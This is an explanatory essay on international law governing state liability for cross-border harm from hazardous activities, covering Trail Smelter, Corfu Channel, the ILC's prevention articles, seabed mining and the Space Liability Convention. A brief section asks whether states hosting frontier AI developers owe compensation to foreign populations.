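# State liability for transboundary harm from hazardous activities

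## What it means for a state to owe compensation abroad

State liability for transboundary harm is the area of international law that covers dangerous activities in one country that injure people or damage property or the environment in another. These activities are mostly lawful and often useful, such as operating chemical works, nuclear reactors and dams or launching rockets. The people harmed across the border may have had no vote on the activity and no share in its profits, and their own courts may have no power over the operator. Whether the host country owes them anything is a legal question and, separately, a moral one.

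The source state is the state in whose territory, or under whose control, the hazardous activity takes place. The affected state is the one whose territory or people suffer the harm. The operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs, and may be an individual, a private firm, a public agency or the source state itself.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Law Commission, a body of jurists whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to codify international law and propose improvements to it. The Commission's texts are awkward to use because they mix rules that already bind states with recommendations, and a draft article that has no legal force can be worded exactly like law.

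### Breaking an obligation, and causing harm without breaking one

State responsibility is what a state owes because it broke an international obligation. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) require that the conduct count as the state's own and that it breach an obligation binding on the state at the time. Intention to harm is necessary only if the particular obligation requires it. Whether carelessness matters also depends on the obligation, and the Commission declined to set a presumption either way. For hazardous activities, the obligation is usually one of due diligence, which means taking the care that can reasonably be expected to prevent harm. A state that took such care has not breached this obligation, even if a serious accident occurs.

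Liability without wrongdoing is a duty to pay for harm from a lawful activity, and it would cover accidents that happen even though the state met its obligations. The International Law Commission left it out of the 2001 articles on state responsibility but did not deny that such duties exist. It gave the example of a state that lawfully takes private property for a public purpose and must pay the owner. The state's obligation in that case is to pay, and it commits a wrong only if it refuses. A claim that a state owes compensation for harm from a lawful activity must therefore rest on a specific rule that creates the debt, because the general principles of responsibility do not create one.

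States have been reluctant to write that rule. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1997 to 2006, recounts the attempt in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission made lawful but harmful activity a separate topic in 1978. Julio Barboza, who took over the drafting in 1985, at first wanted source states to be strictly liable. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful, and by the mid-1990s Barboza had retreated to proposing that the state pay for its own failures of due diligence and the operator pay for the harm regardless of fault.

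The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) contained a draft that would have required the source state and the affected state to negotiate compensation if either requested it, on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss. The negotiators would have weighed factors such as how careful the source state had been and how much it benefited from the activity. The Commission sent the draft to governments for comment without committing itself to it, and it never became law. The Commission's 2006 principles instead assign liability first to the operator, and they do not affect claims under state responsibility.

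The terms "fault", "strict" and "absolute" describe what a claimant has to prove. Under fault liability, the claimant must show that the defendant was careless or meant harm. Strict liability requires proof only that the activity caused the damage, but it allows some defences, such as an act of war or the victim's own recklessness, and often caps the compensation. Absolute liability also requires no proof of fault and allows almost no defences. Lawmakers can apply any of these standards to a company or a state, so describing liability for an accident as "strict" does not specify who pays.

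### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state can act only through people. Milanovic (2020) defines legal attribution as the operation by which the law treats some of those people's acts and omissions as the conduct of the state. Articles 4 to 11 of the 2001 articles list when this happens. A state answers for its organs, from the cabinet down to a local inspectorate, for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for organs that another state has placed at its disposal, even when any of these exceed their powers or disobey instructions. It also answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The remaining articles cover rarer cases, in which private people take over public functions after officials have disappeared, rebels succeed, or a state later adopts conduct as its own.

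Outside that list, private conduct is not attributable to the state. The International Law Commission recognised that one could in theory attribute to a state everything done by its nationals and the companies incorporated there. It rejected this approach, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account.

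Funding a group does not by itself make a state responsible for what the group does. In the case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, an armed rebel force, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that heavy American subsidies did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels, but for the rebels' acts only in particular instances in which it had taken part and given directions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", though in a case about individual guilt. Owning a company is not normally enough either, because a state-owned company is usually a separate person in law. The Iran–United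 States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

A claim about a private company therefore usually rests on the state's own failure to act, which counts as conduct. The students who seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but Iran was responsible because its authorities did not protect the building. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible for the damage to British warships because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave no warning. The claimant in such a case has to show that the state had a duty to act and did not, but does not have to attribute the private act to the state. The arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case did much to establish that states have such a duty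 for cross-border pollution.

A state's failure to supervise a hazardous activity properly does not make the activity illegal. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a state may be responsible for lax supervision of a plant even though the plant remains lawful.

None of this is in a treaty. The General Assembly took note of the articles on responsibility in December 2001 and left their adoption for later, in a resolution reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006). Still, Milanovic describes the attribution rules as widely accepted, and the International Court of Justice has called the rule on state organs customary law, which binds states without their signature.

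### Full reparation

A responsible state must make full reparation for the injury it caused. The classic formula dates from 1928, when the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present court's predecessor, held in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the ...". Restitution, which means putting things back as they were, comes first in principle, unless it is impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit. Compensation covers the remaining damage that can be measured in money, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. Satisfaction addresses injury that neither can repair, through an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Reparation is not meant to punish the state. In the Corfu Channel case the United Kingdom recovered £700,087 for a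 destroyer that was a total loss and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and similar costs, as well as the cost of repairing a second ship.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to pay for the whole loss although it had not laid the mines. In the International Law Commission's view, a state whose wrongful conduct combined with another cause still owes full reparation, especially when the other cause is a private person rather than a second state. The state can subtract damage that is too remote, damage that demonstrably came from the other cause alone, and whatever the victim's own negligence contributed. The Commission bases this view on a handful of decisions, but if it is right, a government that only failed to supervise a plant can owe as much as one that ran it.

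A state can also breach an obligation without causing harm. The Commission observed that some obligations require a state to take precautions, and failing to take them is itself a breach. The other state may then seek reparation, but only in the form of satisfaction, because there is no damage to compensate.

### Who brings the claim, and where

People injured by a foreign state can seldom take their claim to an international court, though human rights and investment treaties provide exceptions. Otherwise they depend on their own state to take up the claim through diplomatic protection, a procedure described in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006). The traditional theory is that whoever injures a citizen injures the state, so the state asserts a right of its own. The Commission called this a fiction and an exaggeration, but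 it still lets the state refuse the claim, pursue it half-heartedly, or drop it for unrelated political reasons. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its Barcelona Traction judgment of 1970 that the victims then have no remedy in international law. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that governments consider acting when the injury is serious and pass on the money they obtain, less reasonable deductions.

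Before a state can claim on behalf of its nationals, those nationals must normally have tried the courts of the accused state. The International Law Commission made an exception for victims who had no relevant link with that state, which would cover people who were living downwind. The affected state can claim separately for its own losses, such as the cost of responding to pollution.

The injured state also needs a forum, and no international court or tribunal can hear a dispute between states unless all of them consent. ELAC (2023), the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, calls this a major difference from domestic law, where a court can compel a defendant to appear. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains, a state can consent in advance to disputes with any other state that has done the same,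 in a clause of a particular treaty, or by special agreement after a dispute arises. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that have given the first kind of consent, well under half of UN members. The number changes over time. The Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records a declaration by Iceland from February 2026, while the United States gave this consent in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985. Even a state that wins its case may have to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and any permanent member can veto that.

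Diplomacy is the remaining option, and most claims of this kind have to be settled that way. A government can protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate, or propose mediation or arbitration, but it may not use force. Settlements normally leave the legal question open. Iran's case against the United States over the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988 ended in a settlement in 1996, without a judgment. Bargaining power matters a good deal in these negotiations, and a state with a strong claim may get nothing if the other state is unwilling to settle.

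### One gas leak, three answers

Suppose a chemical plant stands a few kilometres from a border. A tank bursts, and the wind carries gas into the neighbouring state, where it kills thirty people and ruins farmland. The loss comes to 50 million dollars.

(a) *The state ran the plant carelessly.* The plant belongs to a ministry, whose engineers had ignored warnings about a corroded valve. A ministry is an organ of the state, so its conduct counts as the state's, and the carelessness breaches the duty of due diligence. The source state owes the affected state full reparation, which includes the 50 million, interest where full reparation requires it, and probably an apology. The affected state claims for its own emergency costs and for the families. If the ministry had put the plant into a state-owned company, the company's conduct would probably not be attributable to the state, and the affected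 state would instead argue that the source state had failed to supervise the company.

(b) *A company ran it and the state never inspected it.* The source state is not responsible for the company's conduct, but it is responsible for its own failure to inspect. If due diligence required inspections, and an inspector would have found the faulty valve, the state owes full reparation here as well and cannot deduct the company's share of the blame. If no inspector could have found the fault, the state was still lax, but that did not cause the deaths. The company may also owe damages under national law, in national courts, but the families cannot collect twice for the same loss.

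(c) *Everyone took due care.* The company maintained the tank and the ministry inspected it on schedule, but the steel had an undetectable flaw. No one broke an obligation, so no one owes compensation under the law of state responsibility. The company owes the 50 million, up to any ceiling, if a statute or treaty makes it strictly liable. If an extraordinary earthquake had burst the tank, a strict liability regime with a natural-disaster defence would release the company, but an absolute liability regime probably would not. The source state itself owes compensation only if it has accepted liability without wrongdoing, and no general treaty imposes that for chemical plants. Under the 1996 draft, it would at least have had to negotiate, taking into account its benefit from the plant. Under current law, the families may go uncompensated unless the source state chooses to pay. One can argue that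 it ought to pay because it accepted the plant's benefits and exposed its neighbours to the danger, but that is a moral argument that needs its own defence.

### The question about AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly private firms concentrated in a few countries, so a legal claim against their governments would resemble case (b) or case (c). The International Law Commission's prevention articles would be harder to apply to AI than to the gas, because they cover only activities that risk significant harm across borders "through their physical consequences", and it is not obvious when the effects of software are physical in that sense.

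The debtor might be the developer, the state where it works, or its home state, meaning the state where the company is incorporated or run, if different. In law the creditor would normally be another state, but a moral debt could be owed directly to the people affected. They might claim for harm an AI system has done to them, or for being put at risk before any harm occurs. Pemmaraju reports that Barboza would have let the affected state seek redress only once the source state's failure had led to harm. A moral theory need not impose that condition. The question is whether a state with frontier AI developers owes compensation to foreign populations for the harm those developers' systems cause, or for the risk alone, and whether that debt exists in present law, would exist only under new law, or is a moral one.

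## The duty to prevent harm across borders

The duty to prevent transboundary harm, or the no-harm principle, is a source state's own obligation to keep hazardous activities from injuring its neighbours. It is customary law, and governments seeking compensation for cross-border pollution usually invoke it first. Its classic wording comes from an arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter, in which Canada had agreed to pay before the arbitrators met.

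### The smelter at Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, a private firm, smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, on the Columbia River about seven miles north of the border with Washington State. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reprints the two awards, gives the history. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot chimneys and greatly increased its output. By 1930 it was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, or about twice that weight in sulphur dioxide. The gas travelled down the valley and damaged crops and trees on the American side. A farmer made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage and paid a number of farmers. The settlements stopped in 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

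The United States government had taken the matter up in 1927. The two governments referred it to a standing joint commission, which in 1931 put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The commission allowed nothing for lost taxes or trade, according to a United Nations summary of its report. The company then built plants to capture some of the sulphur, and emissions fell, partly because business was bad. The United States complained again in 1933.

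The convention that the two governments signed at Ottawa in April 1935 settled most of what a court would normally have had to decide. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. Both governments agreed to carry out the decision of a three-member tribunal on whether the smelter had done further damage since 1932, what indemnity was due, and how the smelter should operate in future. The tribunal observed that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage.

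The United States claimed $2,100,011.17, including $250,855.01 in interest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of the claim. The award consisted of $62,000 for farmland and other land without commercial timber, and $16,000 for timber. The tribunal rejected the other five heads of claim. It found that the United States had not proved that the fumes harmed livestock or property in the town of Northport, and that shopkeepers' losses from their customers becoming poorer were too "indirect and remote" to count. It also found that the convention did not provide for interest on the $350,000. Finally, the United States claimed the cost of investigating the fumes as damages for the violation of its sovereignty, but the tribunal held that the cost of investigating damage was not itself damage.

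The tribunal spent most of its effort on proof. The American experts blamed sulphur dioxide for the state of the forests, while the Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. The tribunal thought both sides had probably overstated their case. It relied heavily on automatic gas recorders that the two governments had installed along the valley, and it rejected the theory, which both sides shared, that surface winds carried the gas. It was more lenient about proof of the amount of the loss. It followed a United States Supreme Court decision that once the harm is certain, a reasonable estimate of its extent is enough, "although the result be only approximate".

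The tribunal wanted the smelter to stay open and ordered an experiment over three growing seasons, at Canada's expense, in which scientists tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft. Its final award, in 1941, set hourly limits on sulphur emissions that ranged from zero to eleven tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If the nearest recorder showed 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour or, in stagnant air, stop them. The tribunal found no damage since October 1937 and refused a further claim of $34,807. An indemnity would be due for any later damage, even if the smelter had kept to the limits, but only once the two governments had arranged how to handle the claims.

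The case is famous for the tribunal's statement in its 1941 award that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it borrowed from disputes between American states. Both conditions resemble the test in one of those disputes, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop New Jersey's plans to discharge sewage into New York Bay because New York had not proved its case. The tribunal held Canada responsible for a private company's conduct without explaining why that conduct was attributable to Canada. It also said that Canada had a duty to ensure that the conduct conformed to Canada's own obligations, and later law has built on that duty.

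### Whether Canada was at fault

Neither award contains a finding that Canada or the company was careless. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) notes that some international lawyers, at the time and since, have read the case as imposing a stricter standard than negligence. They can point out that the tribunal held Canada responsible without asking how well it had supervised the smelter, and that it required compensation for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every limit.

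The Trail Smelter case is a weak precedent for liability without fault. Canada had already agreed to pay, so nobody needed to argue about what a careful state would owe. The tribunal said in 1938 that it did not have to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty independently of the convention. The two governments had asked the tribunal to rule on future damage, and that ruling had no effect unless they agreed on a procedure. The damage came from the smelter's normal operation, not from an accident, and the Canadian government had known of the complaints since 1927 at the latest. A state that knows of continuing damage and lets it go on is at fault by most standards, so the case could not show what a state owes when it does everything right and harm happens anyway.

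One of the decisions the tribunal cited suggests that liability depends on fault. The Swiss canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The Swiss federal court first stopped the shooting, but later allowed it to resume with better protection, even though some danger remained. It held that Soleure could not demand that Argovia remove all risk, or take more precautions than it would need for a range in its own interior.

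Scholars have not settled whether a state that exercised all due diligence can still be liable for transboundary harm. Shelton and Kiss (2007), in *Strict Liability in International Environmental Law*, conclude that the arbitration left this question open. Brunnée (1993), in *The Responsability of States for Environmental Harm in a Multinational Context*, describes due diligence as the traditional standard. She finds that neither state practice nor the few precedents show that strict liability applies to environmental harm in general, though she cites writers who conclude that it does. She finds acceptance of strict liability only for ultrahazardous activities, and only within particular treaties. Part of her evidence is that states did not pursue state responsibility after the Chernobyl reactor accident or the Sandoz chemical spill in the Rhine. Their inaction does not support strict liability,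 but it also means that governments have rarely tested the fault standard on a serious accident. Brunnée's reading is still the safer one, because a state that asserts a new and more demanding rule has to show that other states accept it.

### From fumes to a general rule

The legal scholar Bratspies remarks that the principles of Trail Smelter became customary law while many people came to see the arbitration itself as a quaint relic. The International Court of Justice took the first step toward this in the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, not pollution. According to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law*, the United Kingdom argued that Albania must bear the whole loss whether or not it had laid the mines or connived at their laying. Albania replied that it could be responsible only if it had caused someone to lay them or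 had knowingly allowed it.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice found for the United Kingdom, but on grounds closer to Albania's. It held that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge, and that no state may "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Judge Badawi Pasha, who dissented, thought the British argument amounted to liability for mere risk, which he said international law did not recognise. The majority did not adopt that argument either, since it refused to infer knowledge from control of territory alone. But it accepted circumstantial evidence, because a foreign state can seldom collect any other kind. Under this rule, a government that did not know of the danger would seem to escape liability. Later law has dealt with that problem by requiring governments to find out about such dangers.

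States turned the principle into a general statement at the United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration recognises each state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility "to ensure" that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. Read literally, this is a guarantee that no such damage will occur, and Australia read it that way a year later when it sued France over fallout from nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court never ruled on the point because France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The drafting history goes against Australia's reading. Brazil, China, Canada, Australia and several other states had proposed strict liability at Stockholm, but other delegations objected, and the conference decided to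 emphasise that a state would be responsible only if it had been negligent.

Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats the Stockholm text almost word for word, adding that states may follow their own developmental policies as well as their environmental ones. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty was part of international law.

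### What a careful state has to do

The International Law Commission spelled out the duty in its 2001 articles on prevention. The source state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or, failing that, to minimise the risk. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, so the threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" required in Trail Smelter. The duty covers a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of lesser harm. The Commission decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities because technology would soon make it out of date and because the danger usually depends on how and where an activity is carried out.

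The articles then set out a sequence of steps:

1. The state must require its own prior authorisation for any activity within the scope of the articles, including activities that began before it adopted the requirement, and for any major change to them.
2. Before deciding, it must have an assessment of the possible harm across the border.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected, pass on the relevant information, and normally hold back its decision for up to six months while they respond.
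4. If any of those states asks, the two sides must consult and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. The importance of the activity, the cost of prevention and the availability of safer alternatives all count in that balance.

If the consultations fail, the source state may still go ahead, but it must take the affected state's interests into account. It must also keep monitoring the activity, share what it learns, and warn of any emergency without delay.

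The Commission's standard is care that is appropriate and proportionate to the risk in the particular case, so a reactor calls for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than a sawmill. The standard also changes over time, so a safety measure that was adequate when a plant opened may not be twenty years later. The Commission accepted that a poor state may be able to do less than a rich one, but it expected every state to have some minimum of laws, officials and supervision.

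### Two disputes over rivers

The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has since endorsed several of these steps as law. In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The court traced the duty of prevention to due diligence, which it said requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. It also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, although each state may decide what the assessment should contain.

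Argentina won only part of its case. The court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty between the two countries by authorising the mills before informing their joint river commission. But Argentina had not proved that the working mill polluted the river in breach of the treaty. The court considered its declaration of the procedural breach sufficient satisfaction, so Uruguay did not have to pay anything or dismantle the mill.

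In December 2015 the International Court of Justice decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In one, it found that Costa Rica had breached its duty by building a road along Nicaragua's San Juan River without first assessing the effect on the river. But the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the sediment the river carried, and Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The court therefore declared the breach and awarded no compensation.

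Costa Rica won compensation in the other case. Nicaraguan personnel had dug channels through a wetland that both countries claimed and the court held to be Costa Rican. The parties could not agree on a sum, so Costa Rica asked the court for about $6.7 million before interest. In February 2018 the court awarded $378,890.59. Costa Rica had sought about $2.8 million for the damage to the wetland itself and received $120,000. The award also included $236,032.16 for the costs of monitoring and responding to the damage. The court quoted the Trail Smelter tribunal on approximate proof when it explained how it could value trees and soil that have no market price.

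This was the court's first award of compensation for environmental damage. Nicaragua had to pay because its own agents had done the damage on Costa Rica's territory, in violation of that territory, and not because it had failed to supervise a hazardous activity at home. In the disputes over the road and the pulp mill, which were about prevention, the court found procedural breaches but ordered no payment. The duty to prevent harm has still continued to expand, and in a 2025 advisory opinion the court applied it to greenhouse gas emissions. So far, its practical value to affected states has been in securing information and consultation, and they must still prove harm to claim compensation.

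### The attempt to apply it to COVID-19

Lawyers have also proposed extending the duty beyond pollution to fields including cyberspace and artificial intelligence. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted one of the most ambitious proposals. Miller, in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), argues that if a failure of regulation in China caused the pandemic, China may have breached the no-harm principle. Corfu Channel helps this argument because it shows that the principle is not confined to the environment. The seriousness of the harm is also hardly in dispute, since Miller cites more than 600 million confirmed infections and perhaps 20 million deaths. Miller leaves it to the states that might bring a claim to establish what happened in Wuhan.

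Those missing facts would decide the case. An outbreak on a state's territory is not in itself a breach. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses easily fits the Commission's idea of a hazardous activity, and if the virus leaked from one, the question would be how well the state had supervised it. If the virus came from an animal market, the question would be what controls the state should have imposed on the trade in live animals. A late warning would be a separate breach, whatever the origin of the virus, and could support a claim only for harm that an earlier warning would have prevented. A claimant would have to prove at least one of these theories, with "clear and convincing evidence" if the Trail Smelter test applies.

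*International Liability for Harm*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet from the first months of the pandemic, treats failure to warn as the most secure basis for liability and negligent failure to contain the disease as a plausible one. It describes causation as a major obstacle because it is hard to prove that more warnings or precautions would have stopped the epidemic or limited its spread. Causation was easier to trace in Trail, where the gas came from one plant and recorders along the valley could follow it. Deaths from the virus in a given country also depended on that country's own decisions on borders, testing and hospitals.

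Miller answers that the remedy can take account of what the harmed states contributed to their own losses. This is a reasonable way to divide a loss, but it does not show that China's conduct caused the rest. Miller also cites Sophie Capicchiano Young and Chimène Keitner, who question whether China could be liable under international law and whether any claim would be practicable. Legal Planet adds that compensation could be hard to collect. The United Kingdom waited more than forty years for Albania to pay the Corfu Channel judgment, and China has already refused to follow at least one major ruling against it. The post ends by treating the duty mainly as a moral principle, under which a state that failed to take reasonable steps should help those who suffered. One can accept that principle without accepting that China legally owes compensation. The COVID-19 argument is coherent as a legal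 claim, but nobody has yet proved the facts it needs.

### When the state took care and the company cannot pay

A claimant cannot recover from a source state that met the required standard of prevention, however strong the evidence of harm. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea stated this in an advisory opinion of February 2011. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand inhabitants, had agreed to sponsor one and wanted to know what it would owe after a serious accident, which could cost more than it could pay.

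The sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies with the rules, a phrase close to the one in Principle 21. The chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence, which the state meets by making its best efforts, through laws and administrative measures, to secure compliance. The chamber agreed with the International Law Commission that the standard should be stricter for riskier activities, and added that it may change with new scientific knowledge. The state is liable only if its failure to meet its own duties caused the damage, and the claimant must prove the causal link.

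The company is liable for damage from its own wrongful acts, but it may not have enough assets to pay in full. Some governments had argued that the sponsoring state should then pay the remainder, but the chamber found no basis for this in the law of the sea convention. If the state took due care, any damage the company cannot pay for goes uncompensated. The chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, consider setting up a trust fund to cover it.

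## Liability without fault for falling space objects

Space law closes the gap that the seabed chamber left open. If a rocket stage falls on a village abroad, the state that launched it owes compensation, however careful it was and whether or not a private launch company can pay. This is the clearest example in current law of states accepting liability without wrongdoing. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, calls absolute liability of this kind "quite unique in international law".

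The rule began with article VII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes launching states "internationally liable" for damage that their objects do to other states or their people. The article left open whether liability required fault and whether there were any defences. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, settled both points.

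### Who pays, and for what

A launching state is one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility from which it is launched. One launch can therefore have several launching states. If state A's space agency buys a launch on state B's rocket from a base in state C, all three are launching states and are jointly and severally liable. An affected state may collect the whole sum from any of them, and the one that pays may then seek contributions from the others. The Convention also covers failed launches, and commentators generally agree that it covers dead satellites and their fragments.

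Under the Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Its only defence is that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and this reduces liability only to the extent that that conduct caused the damage. The defence is unavailable if the launching state's activity violated international law. The Convention makes no exception for war or natural disaster.

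When two states' satellites collide in orbit, by contrast, a state is liable to the other only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. *Space Liability*, by Gabriele Redigonda, Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, points out that states have never agreed on how to measure fault in orbit, and suggests using the United Nations' 2019 guidelines on sustainable space activities. If debris from the collision lands on a third state, both states whose satellites collided are absolutely liable to it. They divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

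The Convention covers death, injury, illness and damage to property, but it does not protect the launching state's own nationals, or foreigners who take part in the operation or attend the launch by invitation. According to Pedrazzi, the drafters mainly had physical impact and contamination in mind, and lawyers still dispute whether harm from radio waves would count. The launching state owes full reparation, with no ceiling on the amount.

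Lawyers disagree about whether this liability can arise without wrongdoing. Stephan Hobe, another contributor to Bratu and colleagues, describes liability as the consequence of an unlawful act. Pedrazzi argues that the duty to compensate arises whether or not the conduct was wrongful, as a fair way to share losses from an activity that is dangerous but benefits humankind. The text of the Liability Convention supports Pedrazzi's view, because it removes the launching state's defence when the activity broke international law. That rule would be pointless if liability arose only from unlawful activities.

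### How a state makes a claim

Only states can claim under the Convention. The victim's state of nationality has the first right to claim. If it does not, the state where the damage happened may claim, and after that the state where the victim permanently lives. The claim must be made through diplomatic channels within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. Unlike in ordinary diplomatic protection, victims do not have to try the launching state's courts first, but a state cannot claim under the Convention for a loss already being pursued in those courts.

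If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a Claims Commission of three members, one from each state and a chairman they choose together. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chairman then sits alone. The commission has a year to decide and must publish its award. But the award binds the states only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith". Pedrazzi regards this as the Convention's main flaw. By 2008 no state had set up a commission.

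### Why states accepted it

Governments that refused strict liability for pollution at Stockholm in 1972 opened the Space Liability Convention for signature the same year. One reason is that few expected to pay. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most launches, so the other governments gained protection at almost no cost. A general rule, by contrast, would have exposed every industrial state to claims, because they all have chemical plants.

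The two space powers also had reasons to agree. Their governments ran their own space programmes, so they were mostly accepting liability for what their own agencies did, and each was exposed to the other's debris. The expected bill was also small. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) cites a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which one country's space debris was found in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow. The weak claims procedure probably helped too, since no state had to let outsiders decide how much it paid.

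The source of the damage was also easier to prove than in the Trail Smelter arbitration, because with so few states launching objects into space, a state could seldom deny that a large piece of debris was its own. The victims had no part in the launch and could do nothing to avoid the danger, so there was little reason to make them prove carelessness in a foreign space programme.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a Cold War compromise between the United States, which wanted private companies to be free to operate in space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them. It makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including private ones, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. Most lawyers read this as automatically attributing private space activity to the state, which departs from the general rule that a company's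 conduct is its own. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which a state that supervised properly could escape responsibility. This dispute matters less for ordinary launches, because the Liability Convention makes a state liable anyway for damage caused by objects launched from its territory.

States gave up little by making this concession, because private launches became significant only in the late 1980s. A 1975 convention required launching states to register their space objects. The state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object, so claimants have an obvious state to claim against first.

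### Cosmos 954

On 18 September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and broke up over western Canada, scattering debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's account, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union had given no warning. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that any surviving parts had been expected to fall near the Aleutian Islands and that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. The ambassador offered to send specialists, but Canada wanted answers about the reactor and received useful ones only in March and May.

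Canadian forces and the country's atomic energy regulator searched until mid-October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The operation cost 13,970,143.66 Canadian dollars. Canada claimed $6,041,174.70, which covered only costs it would not otherwise have had. The claim excluded interest and the help the United States had provided, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars.

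Canada presented its claim in January 1979, just inside the one-year limit. It relied on four grounds:

1. Under the Liability Convention, the Soviet Union was absolutely liable. Nobody had been hurt, but Canada argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. It had searched and cleaned up to limit the damage, as the law required.
2. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty separately obliged the Soviet Union to pay.
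3. The satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty by the mere fact of entering its airspace and leaving debris on its territory.
4. Absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for activities with a high degree of risk.

Schwartz and Berlin considered the claim for mere trespass extremely weak, because no precedent established liability for an accidental intrusion that did no material harm. The fourth ground was the most ambitious, since it would have extended liability without fault well beyond space activities. No tribunal ruled on it, and Brunnée's later survey did not support it.

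After three rounds of talks in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. This was about half the claim and just over a fifth of the cost of the search. The protocol's three articles do not mention the Liability Convention or any duty to pay. Soviet officials had acknowledged that the debris was theirs, but the Soviet Union never expressly admitted liability.

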